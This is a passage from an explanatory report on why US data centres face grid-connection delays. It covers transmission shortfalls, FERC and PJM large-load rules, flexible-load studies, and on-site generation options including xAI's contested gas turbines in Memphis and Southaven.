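Other regions can't simply copy it. To sell capacity in PJM, a plant's owner has to show that the plant's power can reach customers when supply is tightest, which often requires grid upgrades far away. PJM could let more plants connect before those upgrades are built and sell only energy, but they wouldn't help close the capacity shortfall.

The method also helps data centres less than people often assume. When a line is full, a solar farm can cut its output and lose a few hours' sales, but a data centre has to stop computing or run its own generators. ERCOT therefore still has to study large loads and build the lines they need.

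### Why the US builds so few high-voltage lines

Grid Strategies has counted how many miles of new line at 345 kilovolts or more, the main long-distance voltages, American companies completed each year.

| Period | New high-voltage line, miles per year |
|---|---|
| 2010–2014 | about 1,700 |
| 2015–2019 | about 925 |
| 2020–2023 | about 350 |
| 2023 alone | 55 |
| 2024 | 322 |

Construction of new transmission lines in 2024 was only about a fifth of the 2010–2014 average. That average was high partly because of one large programme in Texas, which built lines to the state's windy western counties and finished most of them in 2013.

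Utilities spend more than $25 billion a year on transmission, but mostly to replace old equipment and build local projects. A utility can usually add the cost of a local project to its customers' bills without persuading another state to share it. A long line between regions may save customers more money overall, but its developer first has to get several states to agree on who benefits and who pays.

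State control over routes makes transmission lines harder to build, because a state commission may see little reason to approve a line that crosses its state's farmland to serve customers elsewhere. In 2023, for example, PJM selected a 67-mile line through three Maryland counties, partly because demand from data centres in Virginia was growing. Many landowners refused to let surveyors onto their property, and the developer went to court to get access. Congress has given FERC limited power to overrule a state, but only inside corridors that the Department of Energy has designated.

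Developers proposed SunZia, a 550-mile transmission line from New Mexico to Arizona, in 2006 but didn't begin construction until 2023, after federal reviews, route changes and lawsuits. In 2024 IFP, a Washington think tank, wrote of ten-year delays in both permitting new transmission lines and connecting power plants to the grid. Ten years is plausible for a contested interstate line, but it is twice the median wait Berkeley Lab has measured for power plants.

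Utilities can send more power through their existing lines. A line's limit depends on how hot its wires become, and wind cools them, so sensors that track the weather often allow a utility to send more power than the fixed rating permits. Utilities can also replace old wires with ones that carry more current on the same towers, which avoids most disputes over routes. These methods take months or a few years. They can relieve a line that overloads for a few hours a year, but they can't bring several gigawatts into a county that has too few lines.

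### Why operators worry about computing loads

Until recently, grid operators had little reason to plan for the sudden loss of customers, as they have long done for the loss of a big power plant. On 10 July 2024, a lightning protection device failed on a 230-kilovolt line in northern Virginia. Automatic equipment tried several times to reconnect the line, and the voltage in the area dipped with each attempt. Control systems at many data centres counted these dips and switched the buildings to backup power after the third one in a minute. About 1.5 GW of demand left the grid within seconds.

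A sudden drop in demand can be dangerous even where power is scarce. Power plants keep producing for a short time after those data centres stop drawing power, so voltage and frequency rise. If they rise too far, other equipment disconnects to protect itself, and the disturbance can spread. This disturbance did not spread, but NERC compared it to the abrupt loss of a large nuclear plant, according to *From Barrier to Bridge* (Bashir, Sherwood and colleagues, 2026).

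A larger event followed on 22 July 2026, when nearly 3.9 GW of data centres in PJM switched to their own generators after a routine disturbance on a transmission line. It was the largest such transfer in PJM's history and affected voltages, frequency and power flows across the whole eastern grid, according to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Proposes New Rules to Protect Grid Reliability* (2026). PJM serves about 10 GW of large computing loads, so nearly 40% of that demand dropped off the grid at once.

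Bashir and colleagues describe a further problem, the sudden swings in power demand that AI training causes. Grids work partly because millions of customers switch things on and off at different times. If every home on a local line used its maximum power at the same moment, demand would be 1.4 to 3 times the actual peak. But the chips in a training run work in lockstep, so they all pause to save their progress and then restart together. Power draw at the largest sites can change by tens to hundreds of megawatts per second, while some of the grid's main controls take minutes to adjust.

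Bashir and colleagues treat the 2024 event as the first documented large-scale case of this kind of failure, which seems wrong, or at least too broad. The data centres disconnected because their protection systems reacted to faults on a power line, and conventional cloud computing sites with the same settings would have done the same. The event strongly supports the case that operators need rules on protection settings, but it is weak evidence about power swings from AI training.

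Better settings should be much cheaper than new lines. In November, PJM asked FERC to approve "ride-through" rules, which would specify how large a disturbance a data centre must tolerate without disconnecting. The rules would apply from 16 January 2027 to new computing loads above 50 MW, and existing ones would get at least a year to comply. PJM believes the rules would have reduced the effects of the July event if data centres had followed them. NERC sent FERC a separate proposal the same month (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*).

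In the short run, such rules may make some connections take longer, because the utility needs an accurate model of how the building's power supplies will behave, and the developer may not have chosen the equipment when it applies. But an operator that doesn't trust a 1 GW customer to stay connected also has good reason to delay it or limit its size.

### FERC's orders on large loads

In October 2025, the Department of Energy proposed that FERC oversee grid connections for sites of 20 MW or more and make those sites pay the full cost of the network upgrades they need. State regulators objected that this would intrude on their authority over retail customers. FERC received more than 3,500 pages of comments.

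Sorg and Paullin (2026), in *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules*, reported that FERC's June 2026 orders to six grid operators were narrower than the Trump administration wanted. FERC relied on its existing authority over transmission service, which a utility typically arranges on a data centre's behalf, and did not claim authority over the connection itself. It could therefore set conditions for the utility's request without taking over the states' role.

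In the orders, FERC defines a large load as a new commercial or industrial customer at a single site that draws at least 50 MW and connects at more than 69 kilovolts. (It deals separately with data centres that share a connection with a power plant.) The main points are:

- Studies should take no more than 60 to 90 days, and applicants should disclose similar requests they have made elsewhere.
- Applicants should meet stricter tests of readiness as their study advances.
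- The utility or other customer that requests service for a data centre should guarantee a minimum payment towards the grid, so that other customers don't pay for upgrades if the data centre never opens.
- Operators should consider cheaper alternatives to new lines, such as ratings that change with the weather.
- Data centres that can limit their draw should have access to services designed for them, including temporary service while utilities build upgrades.
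- Plants within about two substations of a large load should get a faster study.

These changes discourage speculative requests, because a developer that has to disclose its other applications and provide collateral has much less reason to make so many. It is less clear that operators can do the studies in 90 days. They can run the computer model quickly, but they also need reliable data from the applicant and agreement on which other projects to include.

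Some of the legal dispute remains. White & Case questions whether comments from a national rulemaking are enough to support findings about each region's rules. One FERC commissioner, Judy Chang, hoped the narrower approach would reassure the states and invited them to say so if it didn't. Another, David LaCerte, said FERC would go further if the states failed to act.

FERC gave the operators 60 days to respond but let them ask for up to 90 more. Five of them filed proposals in November, according to *Five Grid Operators Respond to FERC With Distinct Plans for Large-Load Integration* (Patel, 2026). PJM proposed to study power plants and large loads together in one year instead of two, and to require proof of readiness earlier. It asked FERC to decide within 120 days, by mid-March 2027.

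John Miller of the Corporate Energy Buyers Association objects in *The Mid-Atlantic region needs energy solutions* (2026) that PJM's plan would slow down both plants and customers. He is right about the risk, because a joint study makes each project depend on more of the others. If a 1 GW data centre drops out, nearby plants may need a new study. But a joint study can also show where a new plant beside a data centre would make an expensive line unnecessary. Whether the plan saves time will depend largely on how many weak projects PJM can remove before the main study begins.

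The orders cover only the six regional operators, but FERC has left its national rulemaking open in case it decides to cover other regions. Even where the orders apply, they do little to shorten the years that utilities spend waiting for transformers and building lines.

### Does the US have enough electricity in the wrong places?

Gillett argues that the United States has no shortage of energy and that the difficulty is connecting data centres, and the plants to power them, to the grid. CSIS disagrees, finding "effectively no 'spare capacity'" nationally and arguing that each new gigawatt of data centres needs a matching gigawatt of effective capacity in the same planning region.

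The empty buildings in Santa Clara and the full lines into Loudoun County support Gillett's view, since another power plant in a distant part of the same grid would not have helped either place. The country also has far more generating capacity than it uses in most hours, which supports his view too. But PJM's last two capacity auctions fell more than 6 GW short of the reserve target. Better transmission lines within PJM could shift that shortage between areas but not end it, although stronger links to neighbouring regions might bring in some power.

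Some of Gillett's own evidence also points to a shortage of generation. A plant that takes five years to go from application to opening supplies no power in that time, so capacity in the queue does not meet current demand. Slow interconnection therefore delays data centres both by holding up their own connections and by holding up the plants needed to serve them safely.

For a developer choosing a site today, the opening date probably depends more often on local wires and transformers than on a regional shortage of power plants. That may change in PJM before the end of the decade. The change will be hard to see from outside, because a shortage of generation is likely to show up as a longer wait for a connection. Rob Gramlich, president of Grid Strategies, told Osmonbekov that utilities generally don't connect new customers they can't reliably serve.

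## Can data centres use the grid's spare capacity?

When utilities study a new data centre, they normally assume it will draw full power in the worst hour of the year. This is a large part of why so many projects need new lines and plants before they can open. A data centre might not have to wait for all of them if it agreed to cut its draw in the worst hours, which would make it a flexible load. The idea works only if the grid rarely runs near its limit, which is true of most grids. PJM's demand has peaked at 160.6 GW but averages 94.5 GW, or 59% of the peak, according to Bashir and colleagues.

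### Demand ranked by hour

Planners show unused capacity with a load duration curve, which plots demand in each of the year's 8,760 hours from highest to lowest. The curve drops steeply at first, because demand is much higher in a few dozen very hot or very cold hours than in the rest, and then slopes gently down to the spring nights when demand is lowest. If the grid can meet the highest demand, the gap between that peak and the curve is roughly its spare capacity in every other hour.

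A data centre that runs constantly raises the whole curve by the same amount. Only the steep left-hand end then rises above the old peak, so the data centre has to cut its power use only in those hours, and only by the excess. The table shows this for a hypothetical grid that peaks at 100 GW before developers add 10 GW of data centres.

| Hours, ranked by demand | Existing demand (GW) | Cut by the new data centres (GW) | Electricity given up (GWh) |
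|---|---|---|---|
| Highest hour | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| Next 11 hours | 97 | 7 | 77 |
| Next 23 hours | 93.5 | 3.5 | 80.5 |
| Next 26 hours | 91.6 | 1.6 | 41.6 |
| Next 24 hours | 90.4 | 0.4 | 9.6 |
| Other 8,675 hours | 90 or less | 0 | 0 |
| Total | – | – | 218.7 |

At full power all year, these data centres would use 87,600 GWh, and the cuts take away 0.25% of that. They make partial cuts in 85 hours of the year, reducing their draw by about a quarter on average. Switching everything off for 22 hours would save the same amount of electricity, but it would cut too much in some hours and nothing in others that need a cut.

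### The Duke University study

Norris, Profeta and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Load Growth*, did this calculation for most of the country. They used EIA's hourly demand data from 2016 to 2024 for 22 balancing authorities, the organisations that match supply and demand in their own areas. These included PJM, ERCOT and the large utilities of the Southeast and West, and together they serve 95% of US summer peak demand. For each area, the researchers:

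1. took the highest summer demand and the highest winter demand of the nine years as the most the grid could serve in each season;
2. added the same amount of new load to every hour;
3. counted any demand above the seasonal limit as electricity the new load would have to give up;
4. divided that by what the new load would use at full power all year, and averaged the result over the nine years;
5. changed the size of the new load until the average matched a chosen percentage.

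Customers in existing programmes already accept the chosen percentages or come close to them. For instance, one programme at the Californian utility PG&E can interrupt a customer for up to 180 hours a year.

| Electricity given up | New load, all 22 areas (GW) | PJM (GW) | ERCOT (GW) | Hours a year with a cut | Average length of a cut (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 76 | 13.3 | 6.5 | 85 | 1.7 |
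| 0.5% | 98 | 17.8 | 10.0 | 177 | 2.1 |
| 1% | 126 | 23.6 | 14.7 | 366 | 2.5 |
| 5% | 215 | – | – | 1,848 | 4.5 |

Most of the cuts are small. At 0.25%, the new load keeps at least three-quarters of its power in 50 of the 85 hours and loses more than half in only 12. (The hypothetical grid above has the same distribution of hours.) Areas with uneven demand have the most spare capacity relative to their size. Arizona's two main utilities need far more capacity on summer afternoons than in winter. California's grid runs closer to its seasonal peak more of the time, so it has less spare capacity relative to its size.

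Norris and colleagues found room for 76 GW nationally at the lowest rate of cuts. That is more than the growth in the highest scenario of Blanford and colleagues at EPRI, in which data centres add a little over 70 GW of peak load between 2024 and 2030. PJM, however, expects up to 30 GW of new data-centre demand by 2030, more than the 23.6 GW that would fit there even at a 1% rate of cuts. Norris and colleagues warn against concluding that the country can do without new plants or lines.

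### What the estimate leaves out

Norris and colleagues' most important omission is the local network. They treat each balancing authority as a single point where any plant can supply any customer, so they count spare capacity in PJM whether or not a line can carry it to Loudoun County. They acknowledge that a data centre could overload the lines around it without raising the regional peak.

Flexibility can also help when power lines are full, depending on the reason. If a line has enough capacity except when a neighbouring line fails, a data centre that can drop its load quickly might connect years before the utility finishes an upgrade. But if the line is already near its limit on most weekdays, the data centre would have to cut back so often that the connection would be worth little.

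The averages also don't show how much a data centre would have to cut in the worst hour. Because the study sets the limit at the highest demand on record, the new load must fall to zero in the hour that set the record. A data centre that can cut its draw by only 25% would still add the other three-quarters to the peak, and the region would need capacity to supply it. The 0.25% is an average over nine years. A data centre may have to cut almost nothing in a mild year, but it could face many more than 85 hours of cuts in a year with a severe winter storm.

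Norris and colleagues also look only at demand, and assume that the grid could serve its seasonal peak on any day of the season. They apply the summer limit to April, May, September and October. Plant owners do much of their maintenance in those months, so part of the capacity that seems spare is offline. Christopher Pilong, who runs operations planning at PJM, told a FERC conference in October that the nearly constant draw of data centres makes spring and autumn harder to manage, according to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM, FERC Focus on Large Load Challenges at Tech Conference* (2026). On a freezing night when gas plants have failed, the grid may also be unable to supply as much power as it did in an earlier winter.

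The researchers think some of their assumptions make the estimate too low. They rightly note that real data centres don't draw full power all the time. They also note that they left out the reserves grids hold above their record peak. This argument is weaker, because those reserves exist to cover breakdowns and unusual weather, and PJM is already short of them.

Epoch AI otherwise relies on the study, but worries that nobody has tried anything like this at close to 100 GW. According to Norris and colleagues, American programmes that pay customers to cut their electricity use had 33 GW registered in wholesale markets and 31 GW with utilities in 2023, with some overlap. Within a few years, data centres alone would have to offer larger cuts than all these programmes combined.

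A later report from the same group at Duke, *Data Centers and Generation Capacity over the Next Decade*, examines how much new capacity data centres will require over five to ten years. The Nicholas Institute, which published both reports, says that flexibility could reduce the amount significantly. It would also shift the mix towards renewables, whereas new gas plants might otherwise supply most of the extra electricity. After the first few years, developers will probably have used the easiest spare capacity, and the remaining benefit of flexibility will be having to build less.

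### How a data centre reduces its draw

An operator can delay work, slow it down or move it. Training is the best suited to delay because a training run can save its progress, pause and resume. Operators have practice at this because chip failures often force large runs to restart. Operators can also lower the chips' voltage and clock speed, which saves power but slows computing.

Inference is harder to delay when a user is waiting for an answer. An EPRI estimate cited by Norris and colleagues attributes 60% of the electricity an AI model uses in a year to inference and 30% to training. An operator can send some inference requests to another region if it has idle chips there, which it often will because the busiest hours differ between time zones.

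A data centre could cool its building in advance and use less electricity for cooling at peak times, but this would reduce peak demand by less than older studies suggest. Norris and colleagues cite an estimate that cooling uses 30–40% of a data centre's electricity. At modern AI sites, cooling and everything else besides the computing equipment together use only about 12%, according to Berkeley Lab's figures.

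Batteries and generators let a data centre keep its chips running while it draws less power from the grid. The batteries that protect against short interruptions last for minutes. A four-hour battery would outlast a typical cut in the Duke study, but it would run down early in a cold spell of several days. Diesel generators can run as long as they have fuel. In July 2026, 3.9 GW of data centres in PJM switched to generators, which suggests that a great deal of backup equipment can carry its load when required.

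Air pollution is the main obstacle to running diesel generators more often. Permits usually limit how many hours they may run outside an emergency, and in 2023 Virginia's environmental regulators dropped a plan that would have let data centres rely on them more. Some developers are installing gas plants instead, which can run for much longer.

### Field trials and Google's agreements

Berkeley Lab found in 2012 that data centres could typically shed 10% of their load within 6 to 15 minutes. Bitcoin miners in Texas have shed much more. One of them, Riot Platforms, at times cut its power use by 95%, and in one month it earned more from doing so than from mining. But mining is unusually easy to interrupt because nobody is waiting for the result.

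The start-up Emerald AI tested the idea in 2025 on a cluster of 256 Nvidia chips in a commercial data centre in Phoenix, Arizona. Its engineers described the trial in *Nature Energy* (*AI data centres as grid-interactive assets*). The cluster ran a mixture of training and inference, and each job had a label showing how much delay it could tolerate. When the grid was under strain, the software slowed or paused the more tolerant jobs. The cluster reduced its power by 25% for three hours without using batteries or generators, and every class of job stayed within its agreed limits.

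A cut of that size would be enough in 50 of the 85 hours in the Duke study. In the other 35, the operator would need to pause more work or use another source of power. The trial was also small, since its 256 chips, at 1,400 watts each, would draw about a third of a megawatt, while PJM defines a large load as 50 MW or more. The software may well manage 100,000 chips, but if they are all working on a single training run, the operator has less choice about which jobs to slow and would have to lower the run's power gradually to avoid disturbing the grid.

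Google has more experience at full scale. Norris and colleagues report that the company has reduced non-urgent computing during periods of grid stress in Oregon, Nebraska and the Southeast, as well as in Europe and Taiwan. In August 2025, after a trial with Omaha's public utility, Google announced agreements to do the same with AI work in the areas served by Indiana Michigan Power and the Tennessee Valley Authority. The agreements are good evidence that a large company finds flexibility acceptable, but Google did not disclose how many megawatts it had promised or for how many hours, so it is unclear how far it will go.

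### Is an earlier connection worth the lost computing?

For a developer facing a long wait, the trade looks attractive. Suppose a data centre's chips last five years and it loses computing in proportion to the electricity it gives up. Giving up 0.25% of its electricity would lose it less than five days of work over the chips' life, 1% would lose it 18 days, and 5% about three months. Connecting a year earlier would be worth far more than any of these losses.

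Yet few data centres have joined existing programmes. Norris and colleagues attribute this to contracts that penalise interruptions, modest payments, and the difficulty of getting many tenants in a shared building to agree. A tenant who has paid for uninterrupted service may not care that the landlord could have connected to the grid sooner. The incentives are better now because data centres that take part can open earlier, and because a few very large companies control both the building and the computing in it.

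Developers can't easily accept an obligation with no limit on the hours of cuts. The calculation above assumes a limit, and lenders will want to know the hours in the worst year as well as the average one. If a region keeps adding data centres faster than power plants, 20 hours of cuts in the first year could become 200 in the fifth.

### Non-firm service

Most customers have firm service, which means the grid operator plans enough capacity to supply them at all times. Under non-firm service, the operator can interrupt a customer's supply when lines or power plants are short of capacity. ERCOT's "connect and manage" method treats new power plants in much the same way.

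Southwest Power Pool (SPP) has designed a service for data centres and other large loads called Conditional High Impact Large Load Service. A customer can connect before the network is ready to supply it at all times, provided it reduces its draw when SPP tells it to. In Texas, ERCOT has taken a similar approach. It introduced an interim process in 2022 for customers with large loads who wanted to connect within two years, and proposed letting those able to follow its instructions connect more megawatts.

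FERC has pushed PJM to offer something similar to data centres that share a site with a power plant. Its December 2025 order included an interim non-firm service, which lasts until the utility finishes the upgrades needed for firm service, according to Mondaq's *FERC Orders PJM to Revise Tariff to Accommodate Co-Located Load Arrangement*. On 18 June 2026 FERC accepted certain rates and terms for this and two other new services, as Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Addresses Arguments on Rehearing and Requires Additional PJM Tariff Revisions* (2026) reports. In all these cases someone chooses the riskier service on the data centre's behalf, usually to get power sooner, whereas PJM's plan for other large loads left them much less choice.

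### PJM's curtailment plan

In its first attempt, in 2025, PJM proposed that data centres could avoid paying for capacity if they agreed to have their power cut first when supply ran short. PJM would make participation compulsory if too few volunteered. Data-centre companies objected that they would get worse service than existing customers who used power at the same time. Utilities argued that PJM had no authority to create what amounted to a new class of retail service. Epoch AI read these as complaints about one proposal rather than about flexibility in general, which seems right, since some of the same companies were signing voluntary agreements.

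PJM's independent market monitor filed a complaint asking FERC to establish that PJM could refuse large loads. FERC denied the complaint and said it expected PJM to file a plan under which these loads would connect and then curtail their use when necessary, RTO Insider reported.

PJM filed that plan on 13 August 2026. Gayed (2026), in *FERC Told PJM You Cannot Curtail Your Way Out of a Shortage*, an investment newsletter, describes its three main parts:

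- From June 2027, new loads of 50 MW or more that had not brought new capacity would be the first to lose power in a shortage. PJM called this Interim Resource Adequacy Service.
- A large load could avoid this by contracting for new capacity of its own.
- PJM would stop buying capacity for the loads that remained in the curtail-first group, beginning with the auction for 2029/30.

The third part would have changed PJM's finances as well as its emergency procedures. If about 7 GW of expected data centres had been in that group in July, PJM would have met its reserve target on paper with the same plants. The risk of a shortage would have remained, but it would have fallen on those data centres instead of households.

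PJM defended this as a way to connect data centres without making service less reliable for everyone else. PJM's *Interim Resource Adequacy Service Proposal* (2026) presents the cuts as a measure for extreme conditions, such as severe heat or cold. There is a reasonable case for treating new loads differently, because existing plants could have served the old ones. But a megawatt of demand when supply is tightest causes the same strain whether the customer arrived in 2017 or 2027, and two identical data centres on the same street could have had very different service.

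FERC rejected most of the plan on 9 October, finding that it appeared to discriminate and to intrude on the states' authority, Howland reported. Gayed quotes FERC's objection that PJM would "dictate which retail customers taking retail service will be curtailed". FERC accepted only the 50 MW definition and a registry of large loads, which should at least help PJM spot duplicate requests.

Gayed thinks FERC got the law and the economics right, and that private contracts are a better remedy. He points to Google's agreement, three days before the order, to buy the output of 890 MW of upgrades at Constellation's nuclear plants. This is new capacity, but the first of it should arrive by 2028 and the rest by the end of 2032, whereas curtailment would have been available in 2027. The order is also a judgement about who may impose a curtailment rule, so it is little evidence of whether data centres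 could cope with one.

The decision leaves the matter largely to the states, according to SEJ's *FERC Nixes PJM Grid's Plan To Cut Power To Data Centers* (2026). Texas, for example, passed a law in 2025 that requires new loads of 75 MW or more to be able to cut back in a grid emergency. But Texas has a grid almost to itself, while PJM would need compatible rules from 13 states and Washington, DC.

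PJM can also file a new version with FERC. Its November filing focused on faster studies, while other grid operators put more emphasis on load flexibility and customers who bring their own capacity, according to Howland. Unless PJM finds another way to exclude data centres without their own supply, it will have to count their demand in December's capacity auction.

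## Can data centres generate their own electricity?

A developer who cannot wait for a firm grid connection and doesn't want an interruptible one can build a power plant beside the data centre. The industry calls this on-site or "behind-the-meter" generation. Some of these sites have no grid connection, while others run their own plant until the utility finishes its upgrades, then keep it as backup. According to *Bypassing the Grid*, a 2026 report by Thomas, the founder of the market research firm Cleanview, 813 small gas generators with a total capacity of 366 MW will run off-grid for five years at Meta's data centre in El Paso, Texas, and may then join the local grid.

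On-site generation lets a developer avoid years of waiting for lines and substations, but the developer also takes over the utility's job of keeping the supply reliable.

### Comparing the options

| Option | Time to first power | Cost per MWh | Main advantage | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small gas turbines and engines | Weeks to months if rented, up to 2 years if new | About $110–220 | One failure matters little | Air permits, noise, high fuel use |
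| Large combined-cycle gas plants | 3–4 years, or longer if turbines are late | About $100–150 | Low fuel use | One failure removes hundreds of megawatts |
| Fuel cells | Under a year for a small first phase | About $120 plus gas | Little air pollution | Factory output |
| Solar and batteries with gas backup | About 2 years | About $110 | Little fuel | Land, long cloudy spells |
| New nuclear reactors | 2030 or later | About $140–220 | Steady output with no fuel deliveries for months | Construction time and cost |

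The costs come from studies that assume different gas prices, interest rates and reliability targets, so only large differences between them are meaningful. For comparison, big industrial customers in Texas and Louisiana can pay as little as $60 per MWh for grid power, according to the IEA's *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (2026).

Many small turbines are "aeroderivative", meaning they are adapted from aircraft engines. Thomas reports that GE Vernova says it can install a 35 MW model, which travels on a trailer, in 14 days. But Epoch AI estimates that a new small turbine takes 18–24 months to get from order to operation. Gas engines are smaller still, at roughly 2–5 MW each, so a large site needs hundreds of them. One developer in West Virginia ordered 2 GW of engines in January 2026 for delivery from September 2026 to August 2027. Planned engine capacity for data centres more than tripled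 to 45 GW in the first half of 2026, according to Martos (2026) of Global Energy Monitor, a non-profit that tracks power plants.

The IEA puts the cost of on-site gas power at $180–220 per MWh when turbines are available only 85% of the time. Fuel accounts for $34 of that, at the IEA's assumed efficiency of 40% and a gas price of $4 per million British thermal units. Most of the rest pays for the turbines, including spare ones. If the owner spread those capital costs over 20 years, the total would be $110–130 by a rough calculation, so the IEA probably assumes a much shorter life for the plant.

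Combined-cycle plants save fuel by using the heat of a gas turbine's exhaust to drive a second turbine. Larger plants also produce much cheaper electricity. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues, 2026) found that, in an example from eastern Colorado with fairly expensive gas, plants of 10–20 MW produced electricity at $250–300 per MWh. The cost fell by about $150 per MWh as plants grew to 320 MW and switched to combined-cycle designs. But large turbines are sold out for years, and only one of the 59 projects Thomas reviewed planned to install heavy-duty turbines on site.

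Fuel cells turn gas into electricity by a chemical reaction instead of burning it, and emit roughly 92% less nitrogen oxide than turbines. In May 2026 the cloud company Nebius signed a ten-year agreement with the manufacturer Bloom Energy worth up to $2.6 billion in fees. The first phase guarantees about 250 MW and is due to start later that year. If the fees cover only that phase, they come to about $120 per MWh before fuel, and less if they also cover later phases. In mid-2026 Bloom made about 1 GW of fuel cells a year and planned to reach 2 GW a year by the end of 2026. A single project in New Mexico, which Oracle is developing for OpenAI, is expected to use 2.45 GW of fuel cells.

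A few cloudy days each year determine the cost of off-grid solar. Newkirk and colleagues compared two places with nearly the same annual sunshine. Off-grid solar and batteries cost $210 per MWh in western Colorado and $610 in foggy northern California, because the panels and batteries had to power the data centre through the cloudiest stretch. A gas generator for those days makes the system much cheaper. Baranko and colleagues estimated in 2024 that a microgrid in the Southwest with 90% solar and gas backup would cost about $109 per MWh, against $86 for gas alone. Finding enough land is harder. The 3.2 GW of panels needed to match a 1 GW data centre's annual consumption would cover about 13,000 acres (20 square miles), and an off-grid site needs more than that.

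Data centres can't get their own nuclear power quickly. Data-centre companies had agreements covering 45 GW of small modular reactors by the end of 2025, up from 25 GW a year earlier, but the IEA expects the first of these only around 2030. The cost in the table is the investment bank Lazard's 2025 estimate for new American reactors, and no one has yet built small modular reactors at scale. Several developers that advertise nuclear power are building gas plants first. Fermi America, for instance, has announced four large reactors in Texas, but the first 2 GW of its project is entirely gas.

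### Why an off-grid site needs spare generators

The IEA reports that gas turbines are available for 85–95% of the year after accounting for breakdowns and maintenance, while data centres typically aim to have power at least 99.999% of the time. Suppose a 1 GW data centre runs on ten 100 MW turbines, each available 95% of the time and failing independently of the others. The chance that all ten are working at once is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. The table shows how quickly extra turbines improve reliability under these assumptions.

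| Turbines | Total capacity (GW) | Share of the year with full power | Time without full power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0 | 60% | 3,500 hours |
| 13 | 1.3 | 99.7% | 27 hours |
| 16 | 1.6 | 99.9994% | 3 minutes |

The IEA's own estimate is similar, at roughly 1.3–1.7 GW of generators for a 1 GW site. If turbines are available 85% of the time instead of 95%, the requirement rises by another 25–45%. Smaller units lower it because each failure removes less power.

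Spare turbines don't help if they all depend on one gas pipeline and it stops delivering. The developer can store liquid fuel for turbines that can also burn it, or install diesel generators as well. A grid handles breakdowns more cheaply because hundreds of plants share the same reserves. A data centre on a grid needs backup only for the grid's own outages, which the IEA puts at between a few minutes and ten hours a year in advanced economies, and the usual batteries and diesel generators are enough for that.

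But not every AI data centre needs 99.999% availability, since training runs can resume after an outage. Newkirk and colleagues calculate that raising availability from 90% to 99% is worth about $200 per MWh in computing that would otherwise be lost, and that each further "nine" is worth roughly a tenth as much as the one before. They find no location where going beyond 99.9% pays for itself on this basis. Thirteen turbines would then be enough in the example above, and the site would still have 900 MW in most of the 27 hours of shortage.

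### Batteries for sudden changes in power

The IEA describes an AI training block whose power demand jumped from 6 MW to 30 MW in a quarter of a second. A typical aeroderivative turbine that is already running can raise its output by about half its capacity per minute, so a 30 MW turbine would take 96 seconds to increase its output by the same 24 MW. Even the fastest gas engines need about seven seconds to go from zero to full power.

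When demand suddenly exceeds supply, generators slow down and the frequency of the current falls. On a large grid, thousands of tonnes of spinning machinery share the extra load. An isolated site has only its own few generators, which may disconnect to prevent damage. If demand drops suddenly, they speed up, which can also cause them to disconnect. Repeated swings also wear out the equipment.

A battery can respond in milliseconds and cover the gap while the turbine catches up. In this example it would supply only about a third of a megawatt-hour, but it would have to deliver 24 MW immediately, so its power rating matters more than how long it can run. At Meta's planned 350 MW gas plant in Bowling Green, Ohio, the batteries can deliver 339 MW for two hours, which also gives operators time to start a spare generator. Chips can also do useless calculations between real ones to keep their power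 draw steady, but this wastes electricity.

Batteries don't solve every problem. Song, Kong and colleagues (2026) warn in *From Grid to Chip* that the electronics connecting batteries, chips and the power supply can interact and cause oscillations, so engineers have to test the whole system together.

### xAI in Memphis and Southaven

Elon Musk's AI company xAI, now owned by SpaceX, made on-site gas power famous. In June 2024 it began bringing trailer-mounted gas generators to a former factory in Memphis, Tennessee, for its Colossus data centre. The first chips had power by early September, about four months after work on the site began.

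xAI's generators brought the first part of its Memphis data centre forward by about eight months, because the site got a 150 MW grid connection in May 2025. They saved more time for the rest of the site, since it had more than 400 MW of turbines at its peak. According to the IEA, xAI reduced the number of turbines after the grid connection opened. Thomas writes that the same data centre would have opened in 2031 if Musk had built it in Virginia and waited for the grid, but that comparison exaggerates the time the generators saved in Memphis.

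xAI did not get air permits before it started the turbines. It argued that temporary machines were exempt for their first year, while environmental lawyers who photographed the site from the air counted 35 of them. In July 2025 the county health department issued a permit for 15.

By then xAI was planning a second data centre, Colossus 2. The company put the power plant for it just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, on the site of an old power station. Thomas counted 1,498 MW of gas turbines at the two sites by mid-2026, three-quarters of the on-site capacity then operating at American data centres.

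The civil rights organisation NAACP sued over the Southaven plant on 14 April 2026. Bloomberg Government's *NAACP Launches Clean Air Lawsuit Over xAI ‘Colossus’ Data Center* (2026) reported that the suit concerned 27 turbines without permits near a mostly Black community. By mid-May there were 57, according to a later NAACP filing described in *Trump admin tries to block Clean Air Act lawsuit*.

Earthjustice, a law group representing the NAACP, says the plant is half a mile from homes and a mile from an elementary school. It says that each year the turbines could release up to 180 tons of fine particles, 500 tons of carbon monoxide and 19 tons of formaldehyde, which causes cancer. Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution* gives larger alleged totals of 47 tons of formaldehyde and more than 5,000 tons of nitrogen oxides, which form smog. These emissions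 figures are allegations that no court has accepted. Residents have also complained about noise, and Law360's *XAI, SpaceX Say Power Plant Noise Suit Claims Are 'Flawed'* reports on a separate proposed class action over it.

In June the Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the NAACP's case. Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026) quotes a supporting statement that Grok "provides critical support" to the military and that limits on xAI would harm national security. xAI argued that the NAACP had no right to sue on its members' behalf and that enforcing air quality rules was mainly the states' job.

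The judge, Debra Brown, rejected the department's request on 20 October and xAI's on 30 October, according to Earthjustice. She ruled that the turbines were not "mobile sources" under Mississippi's air quality plan and that the law allowing citizens to sue over pollution was constitutional, as Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026) explains. Ireland's *Mississippi Court Rejects SpaceX’s Bid to Toss Out Southaven Turbines Lawsuit* (2026) also covers the ruling. She has not yet decided whether xAI broke the law.

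The NAACP wants the court to shut down the turbines that lack permits, require the best available pollution controls and impose penalties of up to $124,400 a day. A full year at that rate would cost xAI $45 million, far less than the billions a gigawatt of AI computing can earn, although the total would be much higher if the court counted each turbine as a separate violation. An order to shut down the turbines would hurt xAI much more than the penalties.

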